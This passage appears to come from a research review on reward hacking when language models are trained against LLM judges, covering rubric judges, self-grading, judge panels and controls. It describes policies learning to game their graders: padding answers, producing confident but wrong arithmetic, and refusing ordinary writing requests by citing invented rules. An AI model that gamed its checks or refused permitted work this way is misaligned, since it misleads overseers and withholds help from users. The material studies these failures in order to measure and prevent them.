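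The HealthBench test changes the prompts, the rubrics and the judge at once, so the fall can't be an artifact of the panel or of the RubricHub criteria. However, the fall is small and comes from one run. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same medical prompts with a different method and three random seeds. Their peak scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. The weak run's fall of 1.5 points is larger than that, and the final difference of nearly four points between the two judges is much larger.

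Yang and colleagues saw steeper declines with their largest policy. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the policy's score from Claude Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA questions, its score from Claude Sonnet fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then every science answer was hitting the length limit, so some of that fall may reflect answers that were cut off.

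### The kinds of error a policy exploits

To find out how the training judges were failing, Mahmoud and colleagues gathered all 53,447 cases across the four runs where the panel unanimously rejected credit that the training judge had given. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge was wrong. The team grouped these sentences into types, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned each case to a type.

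| Type of error | What the training judge accepts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | An answer that meets only part of a criterion with several requirements | 36.0% |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | An answer that never states the required claim, or leaves out the required reason or qualification | 34.6% |
| Imprecise matching | An answer on the right topic, or about a related concept, without the specific claim | 29.4% |

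The most common error by far, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. In the earlier rubric example, this would mean accepting an answer that named the drug but not its dose. Judges made this error even though the grading prompt explicitly told them to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types appeared in almost the same proportions for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. If the policy had been exploiting quirks of GPT-4o-mini, one would expect a judge with different quirks to make a different mix of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics more than from a particular model's blind spots.

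This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the matching proportions suggest. Both training judges come from OpenAI, as do the two models that described and sorted the errors. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to describe only the structure of the errors, not their subject matter, which would tend to make different failures look alike. The mix of errors may also partly reflect the rubrics, because if many criteria have two parts, any lenient judge will often accept answers that meet only one. A better test would use a judge from another developer and have people sort a sample of its errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes another approach, which is to give a rubric judge a known bias and see how the policy responds. A later section covers such experiments.

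If the conclusion is right, a panel will confirm some credits it should reject, because its members have the same kinds of weakness as the training judge, only less often. The conclusion also suggests that better rubrics alone won't protect a weak judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* provides some evidence for this. In one experiment, a Qwen3-14B judge graded without reasoning, using rubrics that the gold-standard judge had written for each instruction. The rubrics brought the smaller judge's verdicts closer to the gold-standard judge's, but policies trained against it still earned high rewards that the gold-standard judge did not confirm.

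### When the policy is tuned to the rubric

The held-out panel grades with the same rubric as the training judge. If the rubric leaves out something important, even a panel that applies the rubric perfectly will reward an answer that neglects what was left out.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. Without the rubric, they rated each pair of answers in both orders, scoring each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities and overall.

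The two versions mostly gave opposite results. On the 432 prompts where neither ended in a tie, the rubric-based majority favored the trained policy 86% of the time, while the rubric-free majority favored the untrained model 82% of the time. (These percentages come from the published counts. The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%.) The rubric-free ratings show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
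|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics gave the policy an incentive to write more. The team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried only 9%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading, padded or wrong. Over training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 28% to 43% for those that reward content and fell from 52% to 50% for those that check for problems.

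Training against a stronger judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rubric-free rating fell by about 2.3 points after training against the weak judge and by about 1 point after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

How bad this is depends on the standard in the rubric-free prompt, which instructed the judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the claims in the answers. When answers to a prompt satisfied more of the criteria that reward content, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). A policy that writes more at the same error rate will therefore do worse on factual correctness under the rubric-free prompt. Some readers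 would accept a few more errors in exchange for a fuller answer, though the prompt's standard is reasonable in medicine.

The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where criteria about errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. There the rubric-based majority chose the trained policy on 68% of the prompts without ties, and the rubric-free majority chose the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the idea that one-sided rubrics cause the damage, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics to test this.

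Rubric training has done better in other rubric-free evaluations. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had two rubric-free judges from different model families rescore the final answers, and reports that the gains persisted. Those judges had a reference answer and weighed correctness, completeness and relevance. Their instructions did not mention conciseness, so padding would have lowered a policy's scores less than it did with Mahmoud and colleagues' judges.

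If a fixed rubric contributes to the problem, changing the rubric should help. Yang and colleagues left out a random subset of the criteria each time they computed a reward. Omitting about half raised the average score Claude Sonnet gave their largest science policy late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, while the reward on the full training rubrics barely changed. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

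### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares the policy's answers to a prompt with and without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts with the rubric added and writes ten answers to each. The experimenter then computes how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average difference:

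$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

$n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of answers per prompt, and $o_{i,j}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$. The two $\ell$ terms are the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), first with the prompt alone and then with the rubric added. The policy generates the answers with the rubric in its context, so they are normally less probable without it, which makes the gap $\Delta$ negative. If the averages were −1.2 and −0.9, the gap would be −0.3, and adding the rubric would make each token about 1.35 times as probable. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's writing without the rubric has become more like its writing with it.

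Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both climb and then flatten tend to correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. Under the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, but the training judge's reward did not show when to stop. With the 14-billion-parameter policy, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same checkpoint, and with the 32-billion-parameter policy the gap peaked 75 steps earlier.

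The gap could also close without any improvement in the policy's ordinary answers, if its answers with the rubric in view got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both weak-judge runs and found that the panel's reward for the rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the untrained model earned 0.75 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the most that the weak-judge policy earned without it. Longer answers don't explain the result either, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

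The gap can stop closing because the policy is exploiting its judge or because it has learned all it can from the training data, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show which criteria the judge is getting wrong, so it can help decide when to stop a run but can't replace the exploitation rate as evidence of tuning. Computing it requires the policy's probabilities, which developers have but outside users of a commercial model often don't.

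Its most serious limitation is that it takes the rubric as the standard. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model's answers. Rezaei and colleagues' training method has the same limitation. They trained the policy without a judge, teaching it to imitate what the original model would write if it could see the rubric, which amounts to closing a similar gap directly. In an audit by a language model, the share of false medical claims still rose from 30.5% to 35.1%. It rose to 45.1% when they instead trained with GRPO against GPT-4o-mini.

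## Errors that fool every judge

A policy with a small transfer gap may still be giving wrong answers that both judges accept. Measuring how often that happens requires correct answers that don't depend on either judge, which school arithmetic problems have.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou's self-grading experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then graded them. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The anchor was whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one.

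The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs on the full test set of 1,319 problems. True accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

Zhou kept accuracy this low by turning off the model's thinking mode and asking for a short structured answer. The low accuracy gave the policy many wrong answers to make convincing. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the pass rate ended only 9 to 13 points above accuracy.

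Since one model both wrote and graded the answers, training might have made it a more lenient grader instead of a more convincing writer. To check, Zhou had the untrained model grade wrong answers to a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had changed, though differently from Su's. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, and they were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

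Zhou ran a control to test whether DPO alone could produce this pattern, keeping the data and the algorithm but choosing the preferred answers by exact match. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. When the judge's verdicts were the reward instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The pattern also appears without self-grading. Wang trained a half-billion-parameter policy against a separate, frozen judge with three billion parameters. The judge's acceptance rate for answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

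### The judge–truth gap

Zhou's main measure is the judge–truth gap, the judge's pass rate $p$ minus the true accuracy $a$. A judge passes the right answers that it doesn't wrongly reject and the wrong answers that it wrongly accepts:

$$p = a(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

$$p - a = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. In the run for which Zhou gives full error rates, the judge ended up accepting 90.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 3.5% of right ones. With accuracy at 0.202, the terms are about 0.723 and 0.007, so accepted wrong answers account for nearly the whole gap. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

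Before training, that gap was already 0.716 − 0.209 = 0.507 because the judge was lenient. Training added about 0.23, and only that increase is evidence of tuning. In the invented example earlier, the 8 points of shared error are the increase in the gap between the held-out judge's score and the true score.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy $a$ can't exceed $1 - a$, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. This bound follows from the definition of the gap, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Zhou also uses a version based on accuracy before training, which can fail if training makes the policy much less accurate. In one of Wang's pairings, with a judge of about one billion parameters, accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while the pass rate reached 1.00. The final gap was 0.98, above the 0.67 that the starting accuracy would allow.

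What experiments can reveal is how close the gap comes to its ceiling:

| Setting | Ceiling (1 − starting accuracy) | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

Training did not inflate the judge's verdicts on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the arithmetic test with reasoning, which Zhou ran only once and on a different set of problems, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth was small because the policy gave few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of them. A small gap can therefore reflect a capable policy rather than a judge that is hard to fool.

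### The same answers under five judges

Zhou then had four other models grade the policy's answers. The first two columns of numbers below come from the mildest of the three runs. The fooled fractions are calculated directly from those columns and correct for how many wrong answers each judge already accepted. The transfer gaps are approximate because they combine that run's error rates with the average accuracy over all three runs.

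| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled fraction | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 | 5 |

The training judge's pass rate rose by about 20 points in this run, and none of the gain was real improvement. An experimenter who used Qwen3-8B as the held-out judge would have found a transfer gap of one point and cleared the policy of grader-specific behavior. With Llama-3.1-8B, they would have concluded that three quarters of the gain was specific to the training judge.

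The errors are therefore partly shared between judges and partly judge-specific, in proportions that depend on which judge rescores the answers. Using a judge from a different developer does not guarantee a different answer. Google's Gemma-3-12B had a higher fooled fraction than Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the policy's own family. Gemma's raw increase of 15 points looks small only because it had already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers.

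Llama's low figure is less reassuring than it looks. Before training, Llama accepted right answers 27 points more often than wrong ones, and afterward only 8 points more often. More than half of that decline came from rejecting more right answers, so Llama had not become better at spotting the errors. A vote that required Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all to accept also passed fewer wrong answers in this run (55%) than it did on average (65%). Llama must have accepted at least as many wrong answers as the vote did. If it accepted them at a similar rate before training in every run, its average fooled fraction was about a third or more.

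Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Qwen3-4B regraded answers from three of the five runs. It accepted 35% of the policy's wrong answers from before training. It accepted 62% and 64% after two runs in which the pass rate had risen (fooled fractions of 0.42 and 0.45), and 31% after a run without a rise. The errors transferred only when the policy had learned to fool its own judge, so the training loop alone was not enough to produce them.

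### Why a vote may not help

A vote among several judges filters out errors only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached the two-vote estimate mentioned earlier by testing nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common label among 100 people counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of pairs that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

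The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for several answers to one prompt, the nine judges were worth about $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, although differences in how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the shortfall.

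Nobody had optimized those sentences to fool a judge. Zhou gives an argument for why optimization should make matters worse. Suppose that every wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, $s$, that all the judges respond to. Judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises, and apart from $s$ the judges' decisions are independent. Now combine their verdicts by any monotone rule, meaning one where an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. Majority and unanimous votes both qualify, as do weighted averages with a cutoff. As long as the rule accepts whenever all the judges do, its probability of accepting the answer, $h(s)$, satisfies

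$$h(s) \geq \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If every judge is nearly certain to accept very plausible answers, the product is close to 1 and so is $h(s)$. The rule also can't become less likely to accept an answer as plausibility rises, so if a policy makes its wrong answers more plausible, every such rule will accept more of them.

In an invented example, three judges each accept 20% of implausible wrong answers and 95% of plausible ones. Training raises the share of the policy's wrong answers that are plausible from 20% to 80%, so the share of wrong answers each judge accepts rises from 35% to 80%.

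| Rule | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 35% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 28% | 82% |
| All three must accept | 18% | 69% |

Requiring all the judges to agree halves the error rate before training but removes only about a seventh of the errors afterward. After training, a majority vote does slightly worse than a single judge.

Zhou's measurements partly fit this pattern. In the run tabulated above, the unanimous vote accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, barely less than Llama alone, so the other two judges added almost nothing. If the judges had erred independently at the same rates, they would have unanimously accepted about 497 wrong answers, and they actually accepted 581. Most of the overlap is therefore explained by each judge accepting most wrong answers, not by a correlation between their errors. When the unanimous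 vote was used as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change.

The argument's weak point is its assumption of a single plausibility signal. If that assumption held, selecting answers that pass one judge should never lower another judge's acceptance rate. Wang's Llama judge is a counterexample, since its fooled fraction was negative for some answers that had passed another judge. When judges respond to different features, a policy can learn to produce answers that one judge accepts more often and another less often, and a panel can catch it. The inequality also constrains little when one judge stays strict, because a low $q_i(s)$ keeps the product low. The argument therefore shows that voting is not guaranteed to work, but a particular panel may still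 help.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, offer some guidance on which judges to combine. Each judge chose between two responses, one of which was known to be preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge, the correlation was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the first three frontier judges alone.

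It is less clear how much choosing judges from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and between models that are individually accurate. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among Google's Gemini judges (0.40) as between frontier judges from different companies (0.42). Changing the kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic grader. Its data could not distinguish shared training from other explanations, such as unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

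### Making the judge answer first

Zhou had more success changing what a judge does than adding judges. The ordinary grading prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently. A stricter version told it to work out the answer before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, with the policy's answer still visible to the judge throughout.

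Under this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge works independently of the answer it is grading, its false-positive rate can't exceed the rate at which it gets the problem wrong:

$$\text{FPR} \leq 1 - \text{solve accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so the limit is about 7%, and the stricter prompt's 71.9% is about ten times that. Zhou concludes that the judge wasn't solving the problems independently under that prompt, because seeing a proposed answer pulled it toward agreement. Hiding the policy's answer altogether gave nearly the same result as having the judge commit to its own answer first. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

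Zhou attributes the whole improvement to making the judge commit to an answer, but the judge probably also reasoned more. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and gave its score before its explanation, so nothing it wrote in the explanation could affect the score. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B solves only 20% to 30% of these problems, yet the answers it committed to were right 97% of the time, so it must have worked through the problems. Testing a judge that has the same room to reason but doesn't have to commit to an answer would separate the two explanations.

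Zhou also used the version with the hidden answer as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the policy from learning to fool the judge, but the policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same.

The method depends on the judge being able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by generating 16 programs for each and keeping the one the judge rated highest. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the selected programs' pass rate exceeded their true success rate by 59 points. Making the judge write its own solution first increased the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points with an eight-billion-parameter judge, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

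The judge also must not make the same mistakes as the policy. Zhou's setup made shared mistakes unlikely because the judge could reason and the policy could not. Two copies of a model that reason the same way might well reach the same wrong number. The comparison also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly. Two good essays on the same subject may share hardly a sentence, so a judge that has written its own essay still has to decide whether the other one is good.

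### Refusals that scored well as creative writing

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gives an extreme example of shared error in open-ended tasks. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained policies against small Qwen3 judges that scored each response from 0 to 9, and used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge. When the training judges scored without reasoning, the policies came to earn nearly the maximum score from them, while their gold-standard scores fell.

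When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary writing requests. It cited invented rules against them and added text vouching for the refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs by hand and found this strategy throughout. Their grading prompt already included a warning against responses crafted to earn a high score, and GPT-OSS-120B still accepted the refusals after they rewrote the prompt to target this pattern.

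Anyone who asked for an essay would notice that they hadn't received one, so a person could see this failure without an answer key. Zhou's arithmetic errors are much harder for a reader to catch. An error that many judges share can be either obvious or subtle to a person, and reading a random sample of outputs is an easy way to check for the obvious kind.

The training judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B, so its high scores are weak evidence that the strategy would work on other judges. When Liu and colleagues trained the judges to reproduce only its scores, without its written reasoning, the policies no longer scored well with GPT-OSS-120B. Yet this omission had barely changed the four-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses (85.1 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale). Agreement measured before policy training was therefore almost no help in predicting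 which policies would fool both judges.

GPT-4.1 is a more independent test. It had no part in the training, and it grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing two responses instead of scoring one. In creative writing the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions, it was o3-mini. Liu and colleagues also entered a second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses. These are the win rates after a correction for style:

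| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The confidence intervals for the two policies in creative writing are only about ±2 points, so luck with the prompts doesn't explain their rank. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, which suggests that finding such a strategy depends partly on the starting model.

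GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 is the benchmark's other default judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to specify exactly. Grading again with Gemini would show whether the strategy also works on another developer's model.

Commit-first judging did not stop the second Llama policy from winning 86% of its comparisons on the hard prompts, where the benchmark's grading instructions tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging either response. Unlike Zhou's judge, GPT-4.1 did not have to reject a response that differed from its own answer. The policy also added requirements to its responses that the responses already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request.

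## Controls that show the training judge caused the gap

A judge's scores can rise further than accuracy for reasons other than the judge's errors. The policy may be too weak to learn the task from any reward, in which case accuracy would have stayed flat anyway. Reinforcement learning also changes a policy in ways that depend little on which judge supplies the reward, such as making its answers more uniform. And a noisy judge accepts many wrong answers even before training. Ruling out these explanations takes extra training runs that change only the reward. In October 2026, Wang published an experiment with a control for each.

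### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Both first learned from 2,000 worked solutions, then trained against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families, none of which had access to the reference answers. Wang used four judges with both policies and the other four with only one each, which makes 12 pairings, with two to four runs per pairing.

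The fooled fraction accounts for the judge's noise by counting only the rise in false positives since step 0. Wang summarized it by its onset and plateau. The onset is the first step at which it reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is its average over steps 101 to 150. He measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The acceptance and accuracy figures below come from 200 held-out problems at steps 0 and 150.

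| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC | Answers accepted | True accuracy | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 | 0.37 |
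| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 34 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | not logged | 61% → 47% | 18 | 0.98 |

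Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. Accuracy, averaged over runs, never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing at any step he tested. With 200 problems the standard error is about 3.5 points, and one run gained 8.5 points, so small real improvements remain possible.

The rows for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy are good evidence that the training judge matters. The starting policy, problems and settings were the same in every row, but the policy solved 33% of the problems after training against Qwen2.5-7B and 2% after training against OLMo-2-1B. The anchor measured both figures, so a difference in leniency between the training judges can't explain the gap.

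The judge had less effect on the kind of mistake. Wang had a language model classify the first error in 220 accepted answers, 20 from each of 11 pairings. Of these, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The share of arithmetic slips was similar under weak and strong judges, at 10 of 40 answers under the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, 12 of 40 under the middle one and 9 of 40 under the largest.

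### Rewarding right answers instead

Wang repeated the training but changed the reward to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, to find out whether the policies could have learned anything with these settings. He calls this the gold-reward control. He trained each policy twice, for 150 steps each time, and tested the trained policies on 500 held-out problems.

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so an inability to learn with these settings does not explain its flat accuracy under the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, but the interval includes zero (−1.5 to 5.9), so Wang does not blame the judges for that policy's lack of improvement. Before the runs, he had wrongly predicted that neither the recipe nor the reward would produce a detectable gain in the larger policy.

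The evidence for a contrast in the larger policy is fairly weak, because it rests on two runs and the lower end of the interval is well within the range of gains compatible with the judge-trained runs. The control is more informative about the declines in the table. After 150 steps with the gold reward, the smaller policy still solved 32% of the 200 problems, but it solved only 2%, 9% and 11% after training against the three judges with the lowest AUC. So rewards from weak judges ruined the policy's arithmetic, rather than 150 steps of reinforcement learning by themselves.

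Wang's results table gives no acceptance rates for the gold-reward runs. Those rates would show whether the judges also accept more wrong answers from a policy trained only on correct ones, which might happen if any reward makes writing more fluent. Zhou's exact-match control tests this for self-grading, and the judge–truth gap barely changed.

### Sharpening

Suppose a policy gives the right answer to some question a probability of 60% and spreads the rest over wrong ones. Random samples are then right 60% of the time, although the most probable answer is already right. If training raises that probability to 95%, sampled accuracy rises by 35 points, but the most probable answer stays the same. This effect, called sharpening, explains the difference between random sampling and most-probable-word decoding described earlier.

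Sharpening can make a judge's reward look better than it is. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings before falling, and that rise alone would have suggested that the model was learning arithmetic from the judge's reward. Wang therefore fixed two criteria in advance. A run counts as sharpening if sampled accuracy reliably rises and the upper bound on the gain with most-probable-word decoding is below the sampled gain. It counts as learning, whether or not it also counts as sharpening, if the gain with most-probable-word decoding is reliably above zero.

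He applied the rule at step 50 to four pairings in which sampled accuracy had risen, and all four counted as sharpening. The largest rise was in the pairing of the smaller policy with Qwen2.5-7B, where sampled accuracy rose by 14.7 points and most-probable-word accuracy by 2.6. The gold-reward runs were also sharpening at step 50, so the early rise comes from the training recipe and is not evidence for or against the judge. Only the larger policy, after 150 steps with the gold reward, met the condition for learning.

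Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came from problems the policy already solved when it always picked the most probable word. On those problems, the sampled answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against Qwen2.5-3B went from 49% to 79% correct. On problems it got wrong under that rule, they went from 11.6% to 21.6%, which is some real improvement that most-probable-word accuracy is too coarse to register. Wang didn't use the rule to check the later steps of the judge-trained runs, apart from a rough look at one pairing.

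### The judge's quality or the distance between judge and policy

It's natural to expect that a policy fools its judge more easily when the judge is weak relative to the policy. On another view only the judge's own quality counts. Wang crossed policies with judges in order to separate these two accounts, and he measured the distance between them as

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{judge AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{policy accuracy})$$

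where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This capability gap has nothing to do with the transfer gap.

The plateau tended to be lower when the judge was better, as measured by AUC. Across the 12 pairings, the Spearman rank correlation between plateau and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), and within each family the larger judge had the lower plateau. The correlation between plateau and capability gap was only −0.30, with an interval that includes zero.

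Wang also specified two comparisons before running them. One compared a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge. The capability gap is larger for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, so if the gap determined how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge, that policy should have taken at least as long as the other. Instead, its fooled fraction passed 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison also gave evidence against the gap determining the speed.

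Twelve pairings still can't show whether the capability gap or AUC has the stronger correlation. Wang had only two policies, and for a given policy the capability gap ranks judges in the same order as AUC. The two correlations can therefore differ only because of differences between the two policies, and the intervals for the differences in correlation include zero. Those intervals are also too narrow because they treat the pairings as independent, although many share a judge or a policy.

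AUC is an imperfect guide to how easily a policy can fool a judge. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUC (0.70) against the larger policy, but the policy fooled Qwen3-0.6B sooner and more completely. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau with the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

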